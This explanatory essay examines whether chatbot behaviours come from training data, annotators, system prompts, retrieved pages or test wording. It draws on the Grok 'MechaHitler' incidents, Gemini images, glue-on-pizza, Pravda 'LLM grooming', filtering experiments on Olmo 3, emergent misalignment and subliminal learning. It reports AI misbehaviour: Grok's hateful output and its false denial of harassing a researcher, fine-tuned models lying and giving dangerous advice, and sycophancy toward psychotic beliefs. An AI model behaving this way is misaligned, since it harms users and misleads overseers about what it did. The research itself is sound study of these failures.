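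Llama 2 did become more formal. Its chat version favored "it is" and "is not", whereas Llama 3.1's favored "it's". Chooi links this to Nigerian schooling, which treats formal English as a mark of education, and points out that a general drift toward formality would have affected both models. But the comparison isolates the annotators' influence only if the two models' post-training would otherwise have affected style in the same way. Meta used RLHF for Llama 2 and DPO for Llama 3, and may well have changed the example conversations and the tone it wanted. Any of these changes could explain the difference in contractions.

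Word pairs containing "delve" appeared 5 times in the Nigerian sample and 22 times in the American one, which was 17 times larger. The word was therefore about four times as common in the Nigerian sample, in line with Hern's suggestion. Post-training raised the count from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. The increase was about as steep in Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators, and the word ended up more common there. Chooi rightly draws no conclusion from so few cases.

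The same counts show that imitation of Nigerian English wouldn't fully explain the models' use of "delve." The word was two and a half times as frequent in Llama 2's chat answers as in the Nigerian sample, and four times as frequent in Llama 3.1's. Even if the overuse began with Nigerian annotators, something else in training must have increased it.

Wu and colleagues still call the mechanism behind the focal words unsettled. The evidence makes it likely that post-training increased the words' frequency and reasonable to suspect preference training, but the role of Nigerian usage remains a guess. Chooi proposes an experiment that could test it by giving identical base models the same supervised fine-tuning, then training them on preference judgments from annotators from different English-speaking countries.

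## The view that the prompt, the retrieved pages or the test explains the behavior

A chatbot's answer also depends on its context, the material the model reads just before writing the answer. The context includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, any web pages returned by a search, and the exact wording of the question. According to a third view, the context causes much of the behavior that people blame on training data, and a company can often stop that behavior without retraining the model.

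This view is much easier to test than the other two. The counterfactual definition applies to prompts too, and comparing answers with and without a prompt takes minutes because it doesn't require retraining the model. But the tester has to know the model's full input, which companies rarely disclose. Companies also have a motive to prefer this explanation, because a bad instruction is a small mistake that someone can delete, while bad training data suggests a fault in the product itself.

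### Grok's outbursts of May and July 2025

On May 14, 2025, xAI's Grok, which replies to posts on X, spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports researchers' guesses about the cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought someone had inserted text about South Africa before every user's message. He argued that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken longer to make.

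xAI then confirmed that an employee had changed the prompt without authorization, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Guzdial was right, though off-topic replies aren't proof. As Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech pointed out in the same article, Anthropic once altered Claude's internals so that it kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. A quick recovery isn't proof either, since a company can also restore an older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The best evidence is xAI's admission, which hardly flattered the company. It promised to publish its system prompts from then on, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

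The second, worse incident came on July 8, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Several commentators pointed to its training data. Riedl told Morrow and Eadicicco, in *Grok's antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, that a model must have been trained on conspiracy theories to talk about them, perhaps on text from forums like 4chan. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall of George Washington University mentioned unfiltered online data. An expert quoted by PolitiFact noted that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* raised the possibility that X's increasingly right-wing users had poisoned that data.

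Riedl is right that Grok couldn't have imitated Nazi rhetoric without learning it from somewhere, but this explains little, because its competitors had learned it too, and so had Grok a few days earlier. As Engadget recognized, a gradual change in X's users can't explain why Grok changed after a single update. Several of the experts, including Riedl and Hall, also thought a recent change to the prompt had played a part.

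xAI's explanation was that an update had brought old instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* puts the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the night before the outbursts. In the apology that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". The company had run what it called ablations, which here meant experiments with the instructions and no retraining. Willison (2025) quotes the three instructions it blamed. One described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, another asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI wrote that these had made Grok reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech.

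On this account, posts on X that Grok read while writing its replies helped cause the outbursts. The commentators who blamed X may have been wrong only about how the posts reached the model.

Around July 6, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and removed it on July 8. Many people thought this instruction caused Grok's behavior, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* still describes it that way. xAI blamed other lines in the prompt. On July 15 it also restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, which it probably would not have done if it had found evidence in its own tests that this permission was the cause.

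But the published prompts can't confirm xAI's account. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about offending people never appeared in the published prompts' history. The public record was therefore incomplete, and an outsider who ran Grok with the published prompt would have been testing a different prompt from the one used on July 8. The statements quoted in the press also don't include how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line.

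The timing still makes the update the likely trigger. Solomon Messing, of the state-media study, thought a change in training was more likely, because relying on one system prompt to prevent Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". This is a good argument that Grok's training had left it with weak defenses, but not evidence of what changed that week. Giving the same instructions and threads to other companies' models would test both ideas. If those models stayed civil, training would explain why Grok was vulnerable and they weren't, and the update would still explain why the trouble began on July 8.

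According to The Decoder, The New York Times tested how xAI's instructions affect Grok's politics by asking it 41 political questions through its API, using system prompts from different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it said the left had been.

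By July 11, xAI's changes to Grok's instructions had moved more than half of its answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good causal evidence that xAI's prompts changed Grok's politics. It also shows that prompts are a crude tool, since Musk presumably didn't want a third of the answers to move left.

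A third Grok problem from that July had causes in both the context and the weights. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. CBS News suggested that training on X posts might explain this. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for the company's or Musk's opinions. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found that a comment in the published prompt also promised "a fix to the underlying model." Turning off search would have stopped the lookups, but the comment implies that the tendency to make them was in the weights.

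### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's images of people after the model drew historical figures with implausible ethnicities. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

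"Tuned" could mean that Google changed the model's weights or that it changed the requests the model received. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* describes changes to the requests. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database likewise says that Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" to users' requests. If so, the image model drew what it was asked to draw, and users couldn't see the full request. Training data is still part of the explanation, because companies rewrite requests partly to compensate for skewed training images. Earlier image generators had usually drawn CEOs as white men.

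### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, advised a user to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from a joke in an 11-year-old Reddit comment. Digital Trends suggested that it was connected to Reddit's recent $60 million deal to let Google train models on its content.

But a model can repeat a page it never trained on, because retrieval lets it read pages that a search has just found. Google's *AI Overviews* explains that the summaries work this way and attributes the glue advice to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". Another summary used a satirical article that a geological software company had republished to answer how many rocks a person should eat. Almost nobody had asked that question before, and hardly any serious page addressed it. Google called this a data void, a topic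 with little good information online.

Google had an interest in blaming individual pages, but later events support its account. 9to5Google reports that when people searched for how much glue to add to pizza, AI Overviews answered from news stories about the original mistake. The model is unlikely to have trained on stories that recent. Google's fixes included limiting satire and user-written content in the summaries, which also fits a retrieval error. The joke came from Reddit, but the training deal probably had nothing to do with the error.

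### The Pravda network

The same confusion arose over a more serious claim, that chatbots were spreading Russian disinformation. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard reported that 33% of the answers repeated the claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) adds that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had already warned that the network seemed intended to influence chatbots more than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

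Grooming could work through training data or through search, and press coverage often confused the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline but quotes a NewsGuard passage about "infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that developers' training data includes the network's content. That may be true, since state media gets into web corpora, but a chatbot with search can repeat a Pravda article without having been trained on it.

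*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested the claim on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. The study used 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard's report, three on widely debunked claims, and five on details so obscure that only Pravda sites seemed to cover them. It ran each prompt four times per chatbot from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

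Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, and only four of these used the link to support the falsehood. All 34 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure ones. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when better sources are missing, and that the results give little support to the grooming theory.

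The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard tested more chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues object that it relied on obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, didn't publish its full prompts or scoring rules, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that repeated it. They acknowledge that their own sample is small. Obscure prompts also made up much of that sample.

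Their evidence about citations is also stronger than their evidence about false answers. If the 21 false answers include the four that used Pravda links to support a claim, the other 17 cited no Pravda site. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, but Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations. The false answers without Pravda links may have come from other websites, fabrication or training, and the study doesn't show which. A model that had learned a falsehood in training could repeat it without citing anything, so counting links can't rule out grooming through training data. Asking the same questions with search turned off would test this more directly.

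Data voids and grooming aren't necessarily rival explanations either, because a propagandist could fill a void on purpose. Lawfare argues that some failures of this kind result from deliberate manipulation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an audit of chatbots that surface Russian state media, also describes data voids as a possible target of grooming. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media cover the subject, which doesn't look like a search for gaps. That is a reasonable argument about the network's strategy, but it matters less to someone reading a false answer, since a site that publishes enough will fill some gaps by accident.

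### Questions that create an opinion

Sometimes the test itself produces the opinion. Many studies of political bias have used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Chatbots often decline to choose, so researchers add an instruction that forces them to.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models answered differently when they weren't forced to choose an option, and that their answers also depended on how the researchers forced the choice. Small changes in wording or letting the model write freely could also change an answer.

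Suppose, for example, that a model takes no side on a statement in 90% of its answers when it can answer freely, agrees in 6% and disagrees in 4%. If a test forbids neutral answers and the ratio of agreement to disagreement stays the same, the model agrees 60% of the time. If the test also records only the most likely answer, the model appears to agree every time, even though agreement led disagreement by only two percentage points in its free answers.

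The format exaggerates the model's tendency to agree in this example but doesn't create it. The tendency might reflect a political leaning or a general tendency to agree with statements. Testers can distinguish these by also asking about the opposite statement. A model with a political leaning should disagree with it, while a model that tends to agree with any statement will endorse both.

Wording can explain much of a striking score, but not all of the slant. Free-form answers can also be slanted, for instance in which arguments they include. *IssueBench*, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2025, used about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues. It found that bias was common, persisted when requests were reworded, and was similar across models. On some issues the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. The replication of The Washington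 Post's test described earlier also found some left-only answers in every condition.

### Asking the model about its training

People often ask a chatbot why it behaved as it did. After Grok wrote violent fantasies about Will Stancil, a civil rights researcher, CNN asked it to explain. Grok replied that it had not threatened Stancil. It then wrote that it was a different version, designed to avoid such failures. But Morrow and Eadicicco report that Stancil had documented the harassment in screenshots on X and Bluesky.

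Training adjusts a language model's weights without recording which documents caused which changes, so the model has no record of its training to consult. A chatbot that explains why it uses "delve" may therefore repeat what people have written about chatbots, including the untested story about Nigerian annotators. If it can search online, it may also repeat news stories. According to xAI, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched online, found the meme about its predecessor and answered "MechaHitler".

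*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, adds that developers train models to write fluent, knowledgeable text, which doesn't necessarily describe the computation that produced it. Self-reports can change greatly with the wording of the question, and models may tend to confirm whatever hypothesis the question contains. If a chatbot says yes when asked whether Reddit made it left-wing, that answer is therefore weak evidence.

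Still, models can sometimes describe habits they acquired in training. Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025, and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) investigated how little training it takes. The researchers fine-tuned one model to choose risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to get users to say "ring" or "spring" without saying the word themselves. The training didn't teach the models to describe these habits. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and counted the answers that matched the habit.

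| Trained habit | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% |
| Getting users to say "ring" | 66% |
| Getting users to say "spring" | 56% |

These figures come from a very small change to a single layer of each model. Many of the questions offered only two answers, so the highest scores are less impressive than they look. But the models weren't just guessing. When the researchers applied the internal change associated with one habit to the test for another, only about 10% to 22% of answers matched.

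Whether this counts as self-knowledge is debatable. Adding a single fixed pattern to a model's internal activity reproduced nearly the whole effect, so training may just push the model toward "risk" both when it chooses a gamble and when it describes itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found evidence of a closer connection between models' choices and their self-descriptions. With sustained fine-tuning, models came to report their learned preferences accurately, and the models that did so used more similar internal computations to make a choice and to describe it.

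Researchers are also training models to give better self-reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls models' untrained self-reports unreliable and adds a small set of weights that makes a model describe what it has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested a similar tool on seven implanted behaviors and detected all of them. The older adapters missed some and consistently reported wrong behaviors in their place, so even a confident, repeated answer can be false. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) recommends checking such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

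Even an accurate report of this kind describes only the habit, not its source. The researchers knew the source of each habit because they had trained the models to have it, and they didn't ask the models to identify the training examples responsible. A chatbot that attributes its left-wing views to Reddit could describe those views correctly without having any way to tell whether they came from Reddit.

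### Checks that separate context from training

Before attributing a behavior to training data, an investigator can change one part of the context at a time and see whether the behavior persists. Each condition needs many runs, because a single changed answer is weak evidence that the change in context caused it. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated identical prompts, Gemini's answers differed on whether they supported a false claim in an average of 17% of comparisons.

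- **Remove the system prompt.** This usually requires a programming interface or a model with public weights, because users of a consumer app can't remove it. If the behavior disappears, the prompt was at least a trigger. Giving the same prompt to other models shows whether they react in the same way.
- **Turn off search.** A false claim that disappears probably came from retrieved pages. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or may be making it up. The investigator should also start a new conversation, since the old one may contain the claim.
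- **Reword the question.** Useful variations include reversing the statement, allowing a neutral answer and asking for ordinary prose. An opinion that appears in only one format is mostly a product of the test.

The effect of one cause can also depend on another. In a hypothetical test, a chatbot repeats a conspiracy theory in 30% of answers when it has both a provocative system prompt and search, but never when it has only one of them. Removing either would lower the rate to zero, so each could seem to explain the whole effect. The investigator should therefore test all four combinations (both, each alone and neither) before blaming one.

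## The view that no particular source can be named

A fourth view holds that it is often a mistake to trace a behavior to one particular source, as people do when they blame the web, the raters or the prompt. Many behaviors may come from thousands of examples across a dataset, each contributing a little, or they may be part of the assistant character that a model learns to play. If so, the question of which documents taught a chatbot to say "your feelings are valid" has no short answer.

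Removing data can help tell these possibilities apart. Suppose fine-tuning raises a behavior from 10% of answers to 50%, and researchers then retrain the model without a tenth of the examples. If the effects of single examples add up, the results should look roughly like this:

| What produces the behavior | Rate without the most responsible tenth | Rate without a random tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the examples | 10% | 46% |
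| All examples equally | 46% | 46% |
| An assistant character that any large set of conversations brings out | 50% | 50% |

If someone has correctly identified the training examples behind a model's behavior, removing them should change that behavior more than removing random examples would. If it doesn't, either no small group of examples was responsible or the method of choosing them failed.

### Rosser and Lee's filtering experiment

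Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, made this comparison on Olmo 3. They started with the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining and ran supervised fine-tuning on about 25,000 conversations, a 1% sample of the original data. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter.

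They then picked seven behaviors on which the fine-tuned model differed from the midtrained one:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- siding with China's government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to 100 questions about each behavior. Rosser and Lee scored the whole training set in several ways to find the examples responsible for each behavior. They used EK-FAC influence scores, a language model that read and rated each conversation, and a probe (a simple classifier that detects signs of a behavior in the model's internal activity). They also compared how fine-tuning had changed that activity on each training example and on questions that bring out the behavior. For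 each method and behavior, they removed the top-scoring 10% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained without a random 10%. They later repeated this with 25%.

For every behavior except refusal, the targeted removals generally did no better than the random ones. The probe appeared to reduce talk of ethical frameworks in one case, but that training run had failed to produce much of an assistant. The most surprising result is for "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2% of the conversations combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it any less.

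That comparison assumes that the roughly 50 conversations with such wording were among the 2,500 removed. The language-model judge may well have missed some, because it was instructed to ignore a conversation's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference and hedging. Deleting every conversation with the phrase would have been a simpler test.

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee built a dataset in which the source of the harmful behavior was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The model gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on the mixture, but not after training on the harmless conversations alone. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

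| How the examples were chosen | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Changes in internal activity | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the probe can clearly find a concentrated source. But the control was easier than the other experiments, because the source made up half the data and consisted of visibly bad advice. The control makes it unlikely that the other experiments failed because the methods were useless, though the methods could still have missed a source that looked nothing like the behavior.

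#### Training on code alone

Another experiment more strongly supports the idea of a bundled character. Rosser and Lee trained one copy of the midtrained model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Both still picked up most of the behaviors, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Coding problems are not a plausible source of a chatbot's politics. They probably contributed little beyond practice at answering as an assistant, and the midtrained model already associated these behaviors with that role.

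Bold type was the easiest behavior to find in the data, so Rosser and Lee also tried editing the examples instead of removing them. They stripped every bold marker from the 25,000 training conversations, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. It must have learned the habit earlier, and this training was too light to undo it.

Refusal was different because coding problems alone didn't increase it, and removing the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest reduced it. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked 25% of examples to the coding problems, refusal returned. Refusal therefore has a source that can be named, even if that source is a quarter of the dataset.

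Rosser and Lee also checked which behaviors the midtrained model already had. It often loses track of the question, so they started its reasoning with "Okay," and separately counted only its usable answers. The gap between the two models shrank for all seven behaviors and closed for some. It remained for refusal, bold type and validating feelings, the three that training on code had brought out least. In another test, they cut off fine-tuned answers just before a behavior appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. It usually produced the behavior, except for refusal and validating feelings. They concluded that fine-tuning had taught the model those two and mostly elicited the others.

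It is unclear why filtering couldn't remove the model's habit of validating feelings, since fine-tuning seems to have taught it. The source may be spread over many sympathetic conversations, few of which use the phrase. The methods may also have selected the wrong examples.

#### Limits of the experiment

The experiment trained only an adapter, on 1% of the fine-tuning data. The resulting model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 reasoning model. Longer training of all the weights could teach habits that this brief training only elicited, and those habits might be easier to filter out.

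Midtraining is a bigger problem because its assistant-style text included an earlier collection of conversations that the institute used to build part of the fine-tuning data. Filtering the fine-tuning set therefore didn't remove similar material that the model had already trained on. Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment on the model from before midtraining, with four times as much training. Filtering worked somewhat better in that test, especially for validating feelings, but they still found the effect surprisingly small.

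The results are therefore evidence against attributing a general assistant habit to a small part of the fine-tuning data. They don't show that filtering always fails after pretraining, since Xiao and Aranguri reduced an unwanted behavior by filtering preference data. They also provide no evidence about which pretraining documents gave Olmo 3 its liberal lean.

### How Olmo 3's values change during training

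If behaviors come in bundles, training should change many of them at once. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) tracked 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, through the training of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Each of the test's 43,960 questions puts two values in conflict without naming them. A language model judged which value each answer favored, and the researchers used the results to rank the values, much as chess ratings rank players by their game results.

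The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and during DPO. An earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning changed it less, and the final reinforcement learning stage barely changed it, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. Fine-tuning raised values associated with safety, such as attention to a user's age or trauma, and DPO lowered them again, although the developers had chosen the preference data carefully.

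Part of this pattern comes from the test, because the answer that best expressed a safety value was often a refusal. A model that became more willing to comply would therefore score lower on all those values at once. The researchers wrote a new test without refusals, and the safety values still tended to move together, though less closely. This supports the view that the values are bundled, but it also means that the 265 values provide far fewer than 265 independent pieces of evidence.

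They next tried to predict the changes from the data alone:

1. For each value, they used example answers to find the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to it.
2. For each fine-tuning example, they measured how the model's activity on the training answer differed from its activity on the answer it would have given itself. For preference data, they compared the preferred answer with the rejected one.
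3. They averaged these differences over the dataset and ranked the values by how well the average matched each value's direction.

The predictions were generally better than chance across several models and datasets, but the researchers call the results somewhat inconclusive. The method failed on Olmo 3's own fine-tuning stages and on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. Training on that dataset made the model less safe, even though the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. This is probably because even the preferred answers were less safe than what the model would have written without the training.

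A random 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as the whole, which supports the idea that values are spread throughout the data. If a few documents caused a shift in values, most samples of that size would miss them.

Sun and colleagues also object to explaining a behavior by its most influential example. After DPO, Olmo 3 began to go along with users' psychotic beliefs. The top-scoring preference pair favored complying with a user over refusing, which seems to explain the change, but the lowest-scoring pair favored refusing. Identifying the top pair doesn't explain why it had more effect than the other. Every behavior also has a most influential example, whatever its cause, because every ranking has a first place.

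The argument is right about rankings. In the ten-document example, all six documents that express the opinion have the same influence, but a ranking with a little noise would still put one of them first. The argument is less convincing against measurements of how much influence a document has. A document would explain a good deal if removing it made a behavior disappear, but almost nothing if the rate changed by a thousandth of a point. A popular explanation that rests on a top-ranked document therefore also needs a measurement of how much the behavior changes when that document is removed.

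Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found further evidence for bundling in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained separate copies of four models, each on a single value taken from Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and measured how the training affected 66 values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the model's internal activity when it acted on the two values was a much better predictor (0.45). So training on one value changes others, but people can't easily tell which ones from what the values mean.

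### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then misbehaved in ways unrelated to code, such as praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. This spread from a narrow flaw to general bad behavior is called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning data contained only flawed programs, so searching it would not have turned up a source for the Nazi remarks.

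The researchers also fine-tuned models on requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment. The explanation must involve what the request implied about the assistant, since only a malicious or careless assistant would add flaws to a program without being asked.

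*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes a mechanism that fits the bundling view, in which harmful training brings out a bad character the model could already play. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that are common to harmful training data from four unrelated fields and exist before the harmful training. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had received no such training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

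Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each question was to the harmful training data. The less similar the question, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting harmful advice as code, or harmful code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half. The internal directions they extracted from models trained on advice had little in common with those from models trained on code.

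If they are right, the behavior depends more on the particular training data than explanations based on a character suggest, though the relevant similarity isn't obvious to a reader. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that misalignment spread more readily to questions that set the model the same kind of task, such as giving advice, than to questions on the same topic. Training on bad medical advice may thus affect a model's financial advice more than its summaries of medical texts, in which case searching the training data by subject would miss the source.

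The dispute isn't settled, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that measured rates of emergent misalignment can change substantially with the judge and the threshold. Large differences within one study are therefore safer to rely on than comparisons between studies.

Harmful examples in real training data usually come mixed with harmless ones, and mixing can hide their effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked the model to write its answer inside a code template, as in the training data, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. In these tests, the rate depended much more on the form of the question than on the share of insecure code.

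### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, the training data contains no visible flaw. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student developed the same trait. A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in the same way. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model, since the numbers seem to carry slight statistical traces of the teacher's state that have little influence on other models.

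Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about favorite animals and similar topics. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in up to 50.4%. But the effect depended on the size of the adapter, vanished when the researchers trained all the model's weights, and nearly vanished (12.9%) when they removed the system prompt used in training. They conclude that the effect is a product of the training method and an unstable way for traits to spread.

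That may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI doesn't disclose. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) also strengthened subliminal learning, and produced it in models that had shown no sign of it before, by training only the table that turns tokens into numbers. They didn't change the layers that adapters usually modify. Subliminal learning therefore isn't limited to adapters, but it is reasonable to doubt that it explains much about finished chatbots. The traits in the original experiments were mostly simple ones like favorite animals, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, according to Nature Asia.

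Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding data from an ordinary model can make a student pick up its teacher's habit. A teacher that always answers in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael, but a student trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. Longer training on the original lists had no such effect, and using twenty times as many lists from the German teacher, without the ordinary ones, brought the rate to at most 4%.

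The proposed explanation is that the model learns what to associate with the trait through contrast. When every example comes from Michael, his name doesn't distinguish some examples from others. When similar lists from other users are added, the slight German traces appear only beside his name, and the model learns to connect the two. The same effect occurred without a teacher. Training on 600 obsolete bird names made Qwen3-8B write like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of answers to Michael, and adding 20,000 current bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%.

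This makes it hard to name a source by inspecting documents, even with perfect measurements. The 5,000 lists have no effect in one corpus and an effect of 72 percentage points in another. The ordinary lists are harmless alone, but removing them would also bring the rate to zero. Both sets are causes by the counterfactual definition, yet each would pass a safety check on its own. All the paper's language model experiments used adapters, so Nief and colleagues' doubts apply here too, although a small image classifier that Clarke and colleagues trained in full behaved the same way.

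### Diffuse causes are still causes

These findings don't show that behaviors lack causes in the training data. If a thousand examples each raise a behavior by a twentieth of a point, together they raise it by 50 points, and a model trained without them would show the behavior less. Even the strangest experiments have a source that can be named. The model doesn't praise Nazis if the insecure code is left out of its training, and the student model's preference for wolves doesn't change if the teacher model has no such preference. However, looking for documents that resemble the behavior fails to identify the source.

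Researchers can also find traits in a whole dataset that they can't see in its individual documents. Hu and colleagues looked for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write a given set of number lists. In 18 of 20 attempts, the prompt they recovered named the teacher's favorite animal. Their method sometimes worked even when the student hadn't learned the preference from the lists, so finding a trait in a dataset doesn't prove that a model trained on it will acquire that trait.

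Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict from a dataset whether fine-tuning on it would make a model deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. Leading models did poorly when only shown examples and asked for a prediction. A system did considerably better by combining ratings of how strongly and broadly the whole dataset encouraged misbehavior with how common each problem was in earlier runs. Given one case where the problem appeared and one where it didn't, it would rank them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such forecasts are useful, but only retraining can confirm them.

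Researchers can run that test much more easily on categories of data than on individual documents. Sun and colleagues sorted real user conversations into a half that encouraged safety values and a half that didn't. A model trained on only the safer half became safer than one trained on all the data, though no single conversation would have had a measurable effect.

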